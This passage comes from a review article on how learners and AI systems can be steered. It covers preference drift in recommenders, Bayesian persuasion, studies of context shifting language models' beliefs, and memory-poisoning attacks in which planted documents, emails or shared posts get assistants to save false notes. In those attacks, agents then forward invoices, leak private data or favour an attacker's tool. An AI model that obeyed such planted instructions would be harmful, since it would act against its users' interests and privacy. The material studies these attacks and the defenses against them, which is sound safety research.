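| One set that someone designates as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set the user could come to have, all of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | May permit only inaction |

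In one of their examples, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a believer, and each later exposure is worth 100 by his new preferences. A system that maximizes the sum of his momentary satisfaction over three or more steps will therefore convert him.

Judging by initial preferences protects Bob, but it fails in a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Once he becomes one, he hates it. A system that follows his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, although he now wants to stop. Dean and Morgenstern's goal of keeping preferences unchanged has a related weakness, because it would also block changes that a person would later welcome.

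Limiting how far ahead a system plans can remove some incentives to influence people, but no single planning horizon removes them all. A system that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, because the first exposure loses more reward than it gains. Carroll and colleagues point out, however, that clickbait is rewarded immediately and erodes trust only later, so discouraging it requires a longer horizon.

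No formula based on rewards alone can determine which influences on a person's preferences are legitimate, so someone has to decide. Bob's case may seem easy, because conspiracy theories are false and his original preferences are obviously the better guide, but the numbers don't include that information. The same numbers could describe good teaching, such as piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves. One proposed standard is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, but we would still have to work out what that is.

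The standard in the last row avoids choosing between versions of a person, and it seems the most defensible where a mistake would be serious. Its weakness is that it relies on a comparison with inaction, which isn't always possible. A therapy chatbot can stay silent, but a video site has to show something, and even random recommendations change tastes in Lankireddy and colleagues' model. Carroll's 2022 experiment has the same problem because it used random recommendations to represent a user's natural development.

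Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. They think AI systems may be able to help people in broadly acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count, as people already do with friends, pupils and patients.

### Evidence from real platforms

Field studies give much less dramatic results than the simulations. In one cited by Lankireddy and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) observed that film recommendations became narrower over time, but that users who followed them had a positive experience. This is consistent with the drift models, but also with a system that was getting better at recommending films its users liked.

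The best-known null result comes from *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), which switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of content, but their political polarization did not measurably change. In contrast, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) found an effect after changing how much hostile political content people saw on X for ten days. Feelings toward the opposing party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale when people saw less of this content, and cooled by about the same amount when they saw more.

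The two results are compatible. The second experiment targeted one kind of content, while the first changed the whole ranking method, whose effects may have canceled out. Both results make it unlikely that feeds quickly transform most users' politics. They provide weaker evidence about slow drift over years or harm to a small group. If a feed moved 2% of its users by 20 points and left everyone else alone, the average would shift by only 0.4 points, which a study of averages could easily miss.

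## Can persuasion steer a learner or a language model?

Someone who chooses all of a Bayesian learner's inputs can push it to almost any belief, because the learner treats each input as an honest sample. A listener who knows how the sender chooses messages is much harder to steer. Economists call this case Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) works through their best-known example, which involves a prosecutor and a judge.

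The judge starts out 30% sure that a defendant is guilty, and she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor knows the truth and always wants a conviction. The judge knows his policy, meaning how often he says "guilty" about guilty defendants and about innocent ones. She never convicts if his statements carry no information, and she convicts 30% of the time if he always tells the truth.

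The prosecutor can do better by mixing truth and falsehood. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, he calls all 30 of them guilty, along with 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant he calls guilty is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, which is enough for the judge to convict, so the conviction rate is 60%.

No policy can beat this, because the judge's beliefs have to average back to the belief she started with:

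Σ P(message) × P(guilty | message) = P(guilty)

In the example, 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. The judge convicts only when her belief is at least 50%, so half the conviction rate can't exceed 30%. The prosecutor can raise her belief in some cases only by lowering it in others. (Unriggable learning processes meet a similar condition, with goals in place of guilt.)

The limit changes little if the judge is slightly imperfect. If she convicts at 48.5% instead of 50%, the highest possible conviction rate rises only to 62%. If she acquits when the odds are exactly even, the prosecutor can say "guilty" about 28 innocent defendants instead of 30, which raises her belief in guilt to 52% and gives him a conviction rate of 58%. Chen and Lin prove that small errors by the listener generally change the sender's best result only slightly, provided that each of the listener's options is the single best choice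 in some situation.

### Listeners who learn what messages mean

Few real listeners know a sender's policy. They must infer what a message means from what turned out to be true the last few times they heard it, and a sender can exploit this by changing what the message means.

Chen and Lin give a simple example. In each round a state is good or bad with equal probability, the listener guesses which, and the sender scores a point if the guess is wrong. Against a listener who knows the sender's policy, the sender can't do better than say nothing and score half the time. A learning listener guesses whichever state has more often come with the same message, and guesses at random if the two are tied. The sender has two messages. It uses the first alternately for a good state and a bad one, starting with good, and sends the second in all other rounds. When the first message is sent for a good state,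 its record is tied, so the listener is wrong half the time. When it is sent for a bad state, its record favors "good" by one, so the listener is always wrong. The listener therefore guesses wrong in three quarters of the rounds with the first message and half of those with the second. The two messages are equally common in the long run, so the sender scores 62.5% of the time.

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, worked out which learning rules allow this. In a version of their main example, a tipster sends an investor one of two messages about a stock that is equally likely to rise or fall. The investor can buy, sell short or stay out. Buying gains 1 if the stock rises and loses 1 if it falls. Selling short gains a tiny amount if the stock falls and loses 1 if it rises. The tipster can profit only if the investor stays out, in which case the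 tipster gains 2 if the stock rises and loses 2 if it falls. An investor who knew the tipster's policy would stay out only when a rise was no more likely than a fall, so the tipster could never expect a profit.

Now suppose the investor learns by choosing whichever action has earned the most in total after the same message. For the first half of the rounds, the tipster is honest, sending message 1 before falls and message 2 before rises, so the investor learns to sell short after message 1 and buy after message 2. Then the tipster swaps the messages. The stock now rises after message 1, and the investor's tiny profits from selling short soon disappear. Buying after message 1 still has a terrible record from the first half, so the investor stays out, and the tipster gains 2 each time. After message 2, the investor keeps buying because buying has an excellent record there, which earns the tipster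 nothing. About a quarter of all rounds come after the swap and have message 1, so the tipster averages about 0.5 per round instead of 0.

The investor has almost no regret in the ordinary sense. Over the whole run, the stock fell as often as it rose after message 1, so always buying after that message would have earned nothing, the same as staying out. But in the rounds where the investor stayed out after message 1, buying would have gained 1 every time. For each message and each action it took, a *no-swap-regret* learner compares that action with the alternatives on those same occasions, and its average loss from not switching shrinks toward zero. Lin and Chen prove that no sender can earn substantially more from such a learner than from a listener who knows the policy, even if the sender knows the learner's algorithm and changes its messages at will.

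Many standard learners lack this protection. The tipster's strategy works against every rule that chooses according to total past payoffs, including multiplicative weights, the entropy learner from the games above. The cap can also fail when the listener has private information, as a bidder in an auction does.

Learning doesn't protect a listener from ordinary persuasion either. A sender who sticks to one well-chosen policy can do almost as well against any no-regret learner as against a listener who knows the policy, so the prosecutor would still get close to 60%. If the learner's average regret is 0.01, the sender's shortfall is at most on the order of 0.1, while the sender's extra gain against a no-swap-regret learner is at most on the order of 0.01. The first bound is larger because a listener who loses 0.01 on average might be making mistakes of size 0.1 a tenth of the time, and the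 sender may get nothing each time.

The protection also takes time to build. Lin and Chen's construction runs a separate learning algorithm for each message. With n actions and s messages, the average swap regret after T rounds is on the order of n√(s/T). For two actions and 100 messages, this falls to 0.1 only after about 40,000 rounds. People seldom send the same sentence twice, so a listener using ordinary language can't keep a separate record for each message. The listener has to group similar messages, and a sender could exploit the grouping.

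### Language models in conversation

A language model's weights usually stay fixed during a conversation, so the state that changes is the context, which contains all the text the model has been given or has written. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe the person talking to the model as a controller who can only add text and observe the replies. The averaging constraint gives little reassurance here because it applies to a listener who knows why the sender chose a text and updates correctly, whereas a model often lacks information about why a document is in its context.

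Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how far context moves a model's own views. They asked a model a question, gave it something to do, and then asked the same question again. They used three measures:

- the model's choice between two opposing statements
- its agreement on a scale from 0 to 100
- its behavior, meaning which tool or action it picked for a task where each option implied a position (a second model, GPT-5-mini, judged which position that was)

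In the tests of deliberate influence, two models debated, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety issues. In the tests of incidental influence, a model read long documents by or about political figures, or researched those figures on the web, and then answered 51 political survey questions. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, then the percentage of behaviors that changed. The persuasion column covers only attempts that relied on factual information.

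| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 / 41 | 73 / 43 | 14 / 10 | 2 / 10 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25 / 40 | 27 / 38 | 18 / 18 | 11 / 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44 / 24 | 38 / 25 | 12 / 9 | 10 / 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24 / 18 | 24 / 19 | 7 / 16 | 5 / 11 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27 / 23 | 11 / 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13 / 26 | 10 / 24 |

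Deliberate influence had larger effects than incidental influence on every model tested with both, but some of the difference may come from the subject matter, because the deliberate tests used moral and safety questions and the incidental ones used politics. The smallest effects are also hard to interpret, since a model that samples its answers may change a few of them when asked the same questions twice.

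On the 0–100 scale, GPT-5 moved an average of 27 to 36 points from its starting position, depending on the technique, and the other three models in those tests moved 9 to 25. Geng and colleagues chose safety requests that one model accepted and the other refused, and found that Claude's refusals tended to convince its partner that a request was harmful. Some of GPT-5's movement may therefore have been toward caution, so a large shift was not necessarily bad.

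Geng and colleagues varied the length of persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude. The models' stated beliefs changed early and then settled, while their behavior kept shifting. A developer who only asks a model for its opinions may therefore miss changes in its behavior. After debates, for instance, Claude changed 25% of its stated beliefs but 40% of its actions.

Reading political texts shifted models' answers toward the politics of the text. With conservative texts, the shift kept growing as the researchers increased the length from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens (words or parts of words). With progressive texts, the models generally shifted early or not at all, perhaps because most of their answers were already progressive and had less room to move.

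The shifts in the models' answers didn't depend much on passages about the question being asked. Using ten survey topics and six texts, Geng and colleagues hid up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each topic. Grok 4 still changed between 83% and 90% of its answers after reading the censored conservative texts. DeepSeek changed far fewer, but hiding sentences had no consistent effect on it either. Removing passages about a subject therefore isn't a reliable way to protect a model's views on it. The researchers suggest that a text's general framing causes much of the shift, though their measure of relevance captures only similarity of meaning, so it may have missed some persuasive passages.

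These models are now out of date. The tests measured beliefs immediately after exposure, so they don't show whether a shift would fade later in the conversation. A shift confined to the context disappears in a new conversation unless the system saves something from the earlier one.

### Estimating what a conversation can reach

Even if we know that a model's answers change, we still need to find out which answers a user could get by trying. Cheng and colleagues estimate this by sampling. They fix a starting conversation, a measurable property of the output and a distribution of inputs, such as requests for a story with a formality anywhere between 0 and 1. They divide the range of the property into N bins and run m conversations with randomly drawn inputs. The bins that the outputs land in make up the estimated reachable set.

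The number of conversations needed follows from a short calculation. If each conversation has a chance of at least p of landing in a bin, the chance that all m miss it is at most (1−p)^m. With N bins, the chance of missing any bin of this kind is at most N(1−p)^m. To keep that below δ, it is enough that

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1−p)

(and that m is at least N). With ten bins and both p and δ at 5%, 104 conversations are enough. The calculation does not depend on how the model works.

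To estimate controllability, Cheng and colleagues repeat the procedure from several random starting conversations and keep only the bins that all of them reach. By their formula, 57 starting conversations are enough to identify the bins reachable from at least 90% of starts, with a 5% tolerance for overstating the set and a 5% chance of failure. Each of the 57 estimates can also fail, so keeping the overall confidence near 90% takes about 180 conversations per estimate instead of 104, or 10,260 in total.

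The guarantee covers only outputs that the chosen inputs produce reasonably often. If one prompt in a million makes a model extremely rude, a sample of 104 random prompts will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker may find it by searching. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees don't transfer to a different input distribution, starting distribution or measured property. Amo Alonso and Pavone write that such certificates hold independently of any prompt distribution, which is too strong, since p is itself a probability under the chosen distribution. A developer worried about manipulation can use a sampled reachable set to see some of the outputs users can cause, but not to rule out others that a determined attacker might cause.

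Controllability was "fragile" in the experiments on formality. A user asked for a story with a given formality, and after each reply the user's next message gave the story's score and the requested score. None of three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, was fully controllable within five turns when the first request contained no examples. Amo Alonso and Pavone, summarizing the result for Gemma3-4B, write that its controllable set covered "barely half the output range". With five examples in the first request, Gemma and Qwen could cover the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3 still couldn't.

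Feedback often made the models overshoot the requested score instead of settling on it. Larger models did better, but after one turn without examples, even the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for scores chosen at random. Controllability also varied by task. Gemma was almost perfectly accurate when asked for an even or odd number or a text of a certain length, but poor at matching a requested formality.

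The user in these tests was open about the goal and the model was trying to help, so failures reflect limits on the models' ability, not resistance to manipulation. They still matter for steering because someone who can push a model in a general direction may be unable to bring it to an exact target. The same method would work for stated opinions instead of formality, using Geng and colleagues' 0–100 agreement question as the measure. It would show which opinions a given kind of conversation can produce, and from how many starting points.

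### How people's beliefs move from turn to turn

Most studies of persuasion measure people's beliefs only before and after a conversation, so they don't show how those beliefs change during it. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a system that measures beliefs after every message. In the standard test, a person rated a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued the opposite side in four messages, and the person rated the claim again after each one and at the end.

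GPT-5 shifted people's beliefs more than a control conversation about an unrelated topic did. This held for standard claims, for decisions from participants' own lives and for spoken conversations. The size of the shift varied widely, however. Moore and colleagues sorted 84 belief histories into two groups. In one, 44 people barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. The other 40 moved a long way early on, then partly drifted back, ending about 44 points closer. The overall average, about 23 points, is not typical of either group. The sorting method would produce groups even if people varied continuously, so these two could be the ends of a single range.

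The people in the second group partly returned toward their old views while GPT-5 was still arguing. The one-number learner never moves back under a steady push, so a model of human persuasion needs something more, such as related beliefs that pull a changed belief back. Asking for a rating after every message may also affect the ratings, since people may want to appear consistent.

The style of argument had less effect than one might expect. Appeals to authority were associated with smaller shifts, both in a group of 32 people and in 750 conversations from an earlier study. Neither dataset showed a clear overall effect of logical or emotional appeals, although those in the group of 32 who shifted a lot had received more emotional appeals.

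Moore and colleagues also tested how well language models imitate people who are being persuaded. A language model acting as judge rated real conversations 80 out of 100 for human-likeness, but rated conversations in which an ordinary language model played the person 65. Conversations with a simulated person that had an explicit network of related beliefs, updated after each message, scored 81. In one test, the choice of simulator changed the direction of the result. A naive persuader moved the ordinary simulated person slightly toward its position and moved the one with the belief network slightly away. Because the judge was a language model, the scores are weaker evidence than a match with real people's beliefs would be. They are still a reason for caution about experiments that use simulated users, including those in which Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated approval.

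### What a model says and what it infers about its user

A language model is a value learner insofar as it estimates what its user wants, and this estimate can change even if the model's own opinions don't. Suppose a man spends an hour arguing for veganism to prepare for a debate, and mentions that he had steak for lunch. He may get the model to say that eating meat is wrong, but it should still expect him to want steak for dinner. A woman who mentions that she has gone vegan gives the model no argument against meat, so its opinion of meat should stay the same, but it should now expect her to want vegan food.

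Geng and colleagues measured the model's stated opinions and its actions, but the actions can reflect both changes in the model's own views and changes in what it infers about its user. For example, they say that choosing a vegan restaurant implies support for veganism. But a model that chooses one after a long conversation with an advocate of veganism may have changed its own view, or it may have inferred that its user is vegan. Cheng and colleagues measured properties of outputs, and Moore and colleagues measured people's reports of their own beliefs. None of these three studies isolates what a model infers about its user.

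The recommender studies by Dean, Curmei and their colleagues come closer, because a recommender's user profile is an explicit estimate of the user's tastes. For language models, Geng and colleagues cite work by Kantharuban and colleagues (2025) in which what a model inferred about its user shaped its recommendations. That work measures an effect of the inference, and the effect is what a user would notice.

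A more direct test would be to have the model predict, after each message, how its user would answer a question, and have the user answer it too. PersuasionTrace already collects the user's answers. Suppose a user's agreement with a claim rises from 30 to 50 during a conversation, while the model's estimate of it rises from 30 to 80. Then 20 points of the rise in the estimate follow a real change in the user, and the other 30 are error. A study would need to record both, because the model's estimate alone would lead researchers to count all 50 points as steering, and the user's answers alone would not show the error.

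## Can an assistant tell a change of mind from a planted memory?

Assistants with memory save some of what they infer about their users as notes, and a false note can influence conversations long afterwards. This takes three steps:

1. *Writing.* The assistant processes an input u, such as a message or a document, and adds notes to its memory M. The new memory is M′ = M ∪ W(u, M), where W is the procedure that picks the notes.
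2. *Retrieval.* In a later conversation, the user makes a request q, and the system selects the notes that look relevant, R(q, M′).
3. *Use.* The model writes its answer from the request and the selected notes.

Changing weights usually takes many inputs, such as the 11 hostile signals for the one-number learner or the 200 poisoned examples in most of Hillel and colleagues' experiments. A note can contain the whole target belief, such as "The user dislikes cooking videos", so the steering time can be a single input. Honest clicks gradually correct a wrong weight, but a false note stays until someone deletes it or the system rewrites it. However, the note has no effect in conversations where the system doesn't retrieve it.

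### From a document to a later conversation

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured all three steps. Their attacker controls only content the user later gives to the assistant, such as a web page, email, shared file or code repository. The attacker can't see the model's weights, its instructions or the user's existing notes, and takes no part in the later conversation.

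The researchers built 700 document-goal pairs from news articles, legal filings, code and other ordinary material. In 500 pairs, the goal was to change how the assistant talks to the user, for instance by inventing a favorite brand, a political belief or a health condition. In the other 200, it was to change what an AI agent does, such as where it sends files. They then tested 400 of these goals in fresh conversations, where half of the later requests were on a related subject.

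GPT-5.5 saved the false note in 99.8% of the 500 conversation cases. A saved note may still not be retrieved or used, so the end-to-end rates are lower. The table gives percentages for related requests, in a system where a separate model picks the relevant notes. The first figure in each cell is for conversation goals and the second is for agents' actions.

| Model | Writing | Retrieval | Use | All three |
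|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 81 | 96 / 90 | 46 / 86 | 41 / 63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 / 79 | 95 / 99 | 61 / 83 | 58 / 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 / 3 | 88 / 100 | 83 / 100 | 52 / 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 65 | 97 / 97 | 83 / 95 | 74 / 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99 / 83 | 95 / 98 | 73 / 82 | 69 / 66 |

Each rate covers only the cases that passed the previous step, so the last column is the product of the other three. For GPT-5.5 and conversation goals, 1.00 × 0.95 × 0.61 is 0.58.

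The models were vulnerable at different stages. GPT-5.4 saved nearly all the false notes about conversation, but fewer than half of those it retrieved affected its answers. Claude rarely saved notes that would redirect an agent's actions, but it acted on all three it saved in this test. When Claude refused, it often told the user that the document contained a suspicious instruction. The other models mostly ignored such instructions without comment, which protects the memory but leaves the user unaware of the attempt.

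When the later request was on an unrelated subject, the attack's end-to-end success rate was at most 1% for conversation and 5% for actions. If 5 of a GPT-5.5 user's next 100 conversations are on the subject of the false note, the note will affect about three of them. In systems that put every note into the model's context instead of selecting the relevant ones, up to 11% of the attacks on agents' actions succeeded even when the request was unrelated.

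The memory's design also affects how often false claims are written to it. In some products, a separate program decides what to save. In the tests, this program saw only the user's request and the model's reply, not the document, so a false claim could be saved only if it appeared in the reply. With this design, the writing rate for conversation goals fell from 99.8% to 75% for GPT-5.5 and from 64% to 14% for Claude. In a smaller comparison, average rates ranged from 24% to 64% depending on which model ran the program.

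Warnings in the assistant's instructions helped some models more than others. The best set of warnings kept Claude and Gemini at zero and cut Kimi's writing rate for conversation goals from 95% to 6%. An attacker who tailored the text to those warnings raised Kimi's rate back to 65%.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved 24 of the false notes, and Kimi saved 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the trial confirms that real products had the weakness but doesn't show how often ordinary attempts would succeed.

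### What happens to the note afterwards

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted text for longer, through 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and team messaging. The text entered once, in something the agent read during a task. In one example, an email falsely states that the user wants all outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves this as a preference may leak every invoice from then on.

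They compared five memory systems, with GPT-5.6-Luna running the agent. The table shows percentages for sequences within one kind of work, after another model had refined the planted text for each memory system:

| Memory system | Saved the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks where the agent obeyed it | Sequences where it obeyed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98 | 93 | 44 | 71 |
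| Graphiti | 100 | 31 | 9 | 30 |
| Letta | 96 | 72 | 46 | 51 |
| Mem0 | 77 | 72 | 21 | 40 |
| Memora | 99 | 93 | 30 | 67 |

Graphiti saved the text every time but was the least affected of the five systems, because its searches return short facts extracted from past sessions, and these often omit the planted instruction. A test of only whether systems save false text would have ranked it worst.

When an agent obeys a planted note, the memory system also records that session, and the record may repeat the instruction. In Letta, 53% of the retrievals that returned planted text included both the original and later copies, compared with 21% before the refinement. Deleting the original note may not be enough. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching notes can make an instruction look like an established requirement.

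A long honest history weakened the attack. The researchers filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, then ran tasks from all four kinds of work. Letta's agent never obeyed the planted note in later tasks. With Memora, the agent obeyed it in only 5% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of the sequences. The honest conversations seem to have helped mainly by crowding the note out of search results. They didn't correct it the way honest signals correct the one-number learner, so a request that closely matches the note could still retrieve it.

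An attacker can plant a note in an assistant's memory through ordinary email. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) attacked five personal-assistant agents this way in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. The agents saved about 98% of the planted notes and later acted on about 60%.

Microsoft reported real attempts to plant memories in assistants, all of them advertising by 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies hid more than 50 different prompts behind web buttons labeled "Summarize with AI", telling assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. These numbers count attempts, whether or not an assistant saved the instruction.

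### A true preference that belongs to someone else

*Is it my preference?* (Bu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses no false statements and gets around an obvious defense, which is to record where each note came from and distrust outside sources.

The setting is a website where AI agents share experiences. The attacker's agent posts a conversation in which its own user says they prefer a particular tool, which may be true. A second agent reads the post and mistakenly records the preference as its own user's. The post correctly names its publisher, so checking its source reveals nothing wrong.

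The second agent then chose the attacker's tool for 92% of relevant requests, averaged over five memory systems and six models. In a more harmful version, it also passed private information to the tool 70% of the time. A model that screened the posts for security problems judged them harmless in all five subject areas tested.

Bu and colleagues ran these tests on a simulated site, and the results varied with the memory system and the model. The cause was fairly clearly that preferences were assigned to the wrong owner. Three of the memory systems stored 76% to 99% of the entries about the tool as their own user's preference, without mentioning the attacker. When the agent used such an entry, it chose the attacker's tool more than 90% of the time, compared with about 9% for entries that kept the right owner. A memory system therefore needs to record whose preference a note describes as well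 as who supplied the text.

### Why a simple rule can't separate them

An assistant that never changed its notes would avoid planted preferences, but the notes would soon be out of date. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has noted that its user likes detailed technical explanations. Six weeks later, it reads a sentence saying that the user now wants short summaries without code. The user may have moved into management, or may want short answers for daily meetings and long ones for design reviews. The same words could also be a sarcastic reply to a long answer, or an attacker may have planted them in a document that the assistant looked up.

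Assistants often rely on two simple cues, which are how long ago something last confirmed the old preference and which channel the new claim came through. An attacker can imitate both to some extent, by choosing when a claim appears and where. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that uses only these cues:

P(accept a planted change) + P(reject a genuine change) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the smallest total variation distance between genuine and planted changes that an attacker can achieve. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two kinds of change give to the same set of observations. It is 0 if the cues look the same for both and 1 if they never overlap.

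The observations that lead a rule to accept a change are one such set, so the rule's acceptance rates for genuine and planted changes can't differ by more than the distance. If the distance is 0.2, a rule that accepts 90% of genuine changes must also accept at least 70% of planted ones. A stricter rule that accepts only 10% of planted changes can accept at most 30% of genuine ones.

Suppose the assistant can tell genuine changes from planted ones only by the channel they arrive through. Users express 70% of their genuine changes in their own messages and 30% in shared documents. The attacker gets half of the planted claims into text that users paste into their messages and leaves the other half in documents. The two kinds of change then differ by 20 percentage points on each channel, which is a distance of 0.2. If the assistant accepts only claims in messages, it rejects 30% of genuine changes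 and accepts 50% of planted ones. These error rates add up to 80%, the minimum possible at that distance. To reject only 10% of genuine changes, the assistant also has to accept two thirds of the claims in documents, and it then accepts 83% of planted ones, which is above the minimum of 70% given by the bound.

In Hossain and colleagues' test data, the measured distance was 0.335 for one attacker, so the two error rates had to add up to at least 66.5%. A filter that trusted only the user's channel accepted 20.8% of planted changes and rejected 45.6% of comparable genuine ones, which add up to almost exactly that minimum. On these data, further tuning could have reduced one error rate only by raising the other.

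### What a better memory can do

The bound can be lower if the assistant uses more evidence. Two claims that arrive on the same channel after the same number of days can still differ in whether the user has gone back and forth on the subject before, or whether anything since has supported the new claim. Hossain and colleagues trained a classifier on the whole history, and it correctly distinguished genuine changes from planted ones about 83.5% of the time. They infer that the distance is at least 0.61 when a rule can use the history, so the minimum for the two errors combined drops to 39% or less. This again holds for one attacker, and a cleverer one might imitate more of the history.

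The CAPTURE system keeps a running estimate of the user's preferences that accounts for the time between events. For each new claim, it can keep the old note, add a new one, limit a note to one context, replace the old note, quarantine the claim or ask the user.

The notes sit in three layers that fade at different speeds. Apart from a learned adjustment, a note about the user's lasting values keeps 93% of its confidence after a week without confirmation, a note about a particular project keeps 50%, and a note about a passing goal keeps 3%. Replacing a lasting preference takes two convincing messages from the user in different sessions, or three in one session, which raises the steering time from one input to at least two. This requirement gives less protection on subjects the assistant has no notes on yet, and much of the advertising that Microsoft found probably concerns such subjects.

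A claim in quarantine can't influence any answer. CAPTURE deletes it after 14 days unless further evidence supports it. Such deletions accounted for 58% of the attacks that CAPTURE blocked.

Hossain and colleagues tested the system on simulated users, with 192 attempts to plant a preference and 132 genuine changes of preference. A fixed attacker used the same attacks against every system. An adaptive attacker used a copy of CAPTURE's trained weights to choose among 32 wordings of each claim.

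| System | Planted preference affected an answer, fixed attacker | Same, adaptive attacker | Genuine changes followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts recent notes | 51.6% | not tested | 85.7% |
| Trusts only the user's channel | 20.0% | 22.1% | 74.1% |
| Simpler model with the same training labels | 15.9% | 27.9% | 82.1% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 24.7% | 83.5% |

Against the fixed attacker, CAPTURE was safer than the channel filter and followed more of its users' genuine changes of mind. Against the adaptive attacker, CAPTURE again followed more genuine changes, but attacks succeeded slightly less often against the filter, a difference within the margin of error. The simpler model came fairly close to CAPTURE on most measures, so much of the benefit seems to come from training on labeled examples of genuine and planted changes rather than from CAPTURE's layers.

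We can't use these percentages directly in the bound, because the planted and genuine changes in the table concern different subjects and situations. CAPTURE also uses evidence that the bound for simple rules leaves out.

The attacks that still worked were mostly the ones that looked most like the user. About half of the fixed attacker's successes came from attacker-written text that the user had pasted into the conversation. The channel filter let through 43.6% of these attacks, compared with 17.5% for CAPTURE. Another fifth of the successes came from slow attacks, which repeated a small shift over many turns. Hossain and colleagues don't claim to have solved these, because a slow attack looks like a gradual change of taste. Hu and Duan encountered the same ambiguity with learners that update their weights.

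### Asking the user

The bound applies to rules based on evidence an attacker can imitate. If the assistant asks "Do you want shorter answers from now on?", the user's reply is new evidence that an attacker who can only plant text in documents can't write.

Questions annoy people, and the answers are sometimes wrong. Let κ be the harm done by asking a question, as a fraction of the harm done by one mistake, and let e be the chance that the answer is wrong. Hossain and colleagues show that asking is worthwhile when the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong exceeds κ + e.

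Suppose planted and genuine changes are equally common and the distance is 0.2. The best rule that never asks is then wrong half of 1 − 0.2, or 40%, of the time. Count each mistake as a loss of 1 and each question as a loss of 0.1. If 8% of answers are wrong, asking every time has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.08 = 0.18 per claim, compared with 0.4 for never asking. Asking is worse when the assistant is already 95% sure, because deciding without asking then has an expected loss of only 0.05.

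An assistant can't ask about everything, so CAPTURE asks questions in at most about one turn in twelve. Turning the questions off raised the fixed attacker's success rate by 5 percentage points and lowered the share of genuine changes it followed by 3.6 points. The same number of questions helped a simpler system, which replaces an old note whenever a new claim contradicts it, by a similar amount. Attacks on that system still succeeded 30.5% of the time, down from 34.8% without questions, so questions alone don't make a weak memory safe.

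An assistant that asks only when it is unsure also has to recognize when it should be unsure, and the agents in Bu and colleagues' study might not have done so. The researchers told three memory systems to label each preference as their own user's or someone else's. One system mislabeled 92% of the attacker's entries, and the other two mislabeled all of them. CAPTURE's tests didn't include this attack.

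The proof also assumes that the attacker can't corrupt the user's answer, and it counts a change as genuine partly because the user confirms it. These assumptions make asking the user look good almost by definition. Real users may agree without reading the question or forget what they said last month. Someone may also have persuaded them to adopt the new preference, in which case a truthful "yes" doesn't show whether the change was legitimate.

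No real person answered CAPTURE's questions in any of the tests. On the main benchmark, a language model wrote the users' histories, each only 12 to 20 events long, and the answers came from stored responses. Hossain and colleagues also collected real histories from 40 people over two to three weeks, then added their own attacks. CAPTURE let 12% of these attacks affect an answer, but the replies to its questions came from labels the participants had already given, with no errors. Twelve outsiders wrote 240 further attacks, of which 18% succeeded, but these targeted simulated users. A separate benchmark with six-month histories contained no attacks. Nobody has tested the system on real users' histories with attacks written by outsiders, or measured how well people answer such questions after months of being asked.

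## What can limit how far a learner is steered?

Quarantining claims and asking questions suit an assistant that keeps notes. Most other value learners store what they learn as numbers. A designer can protect these learners by changing one of four parts of the attacker's control problem: which inputs the learner accepts, how much each input counts, what pulls the learner's state back, and what the attacker can observe.

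### Accepting fewer inputs and counting them less

Clipping signals to a fixed range limits how far a given share of false signals can move an average, but the designer has to know a sensible range in advance. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) describes an algorithm that doesn't need such a range. In its setting, each reward has a fixed probability, below one half, of coming from an attacker, who can make it any size. The algorithm replaces the plain average with a robust estimate of the mean, which a few extreme values can't move far.

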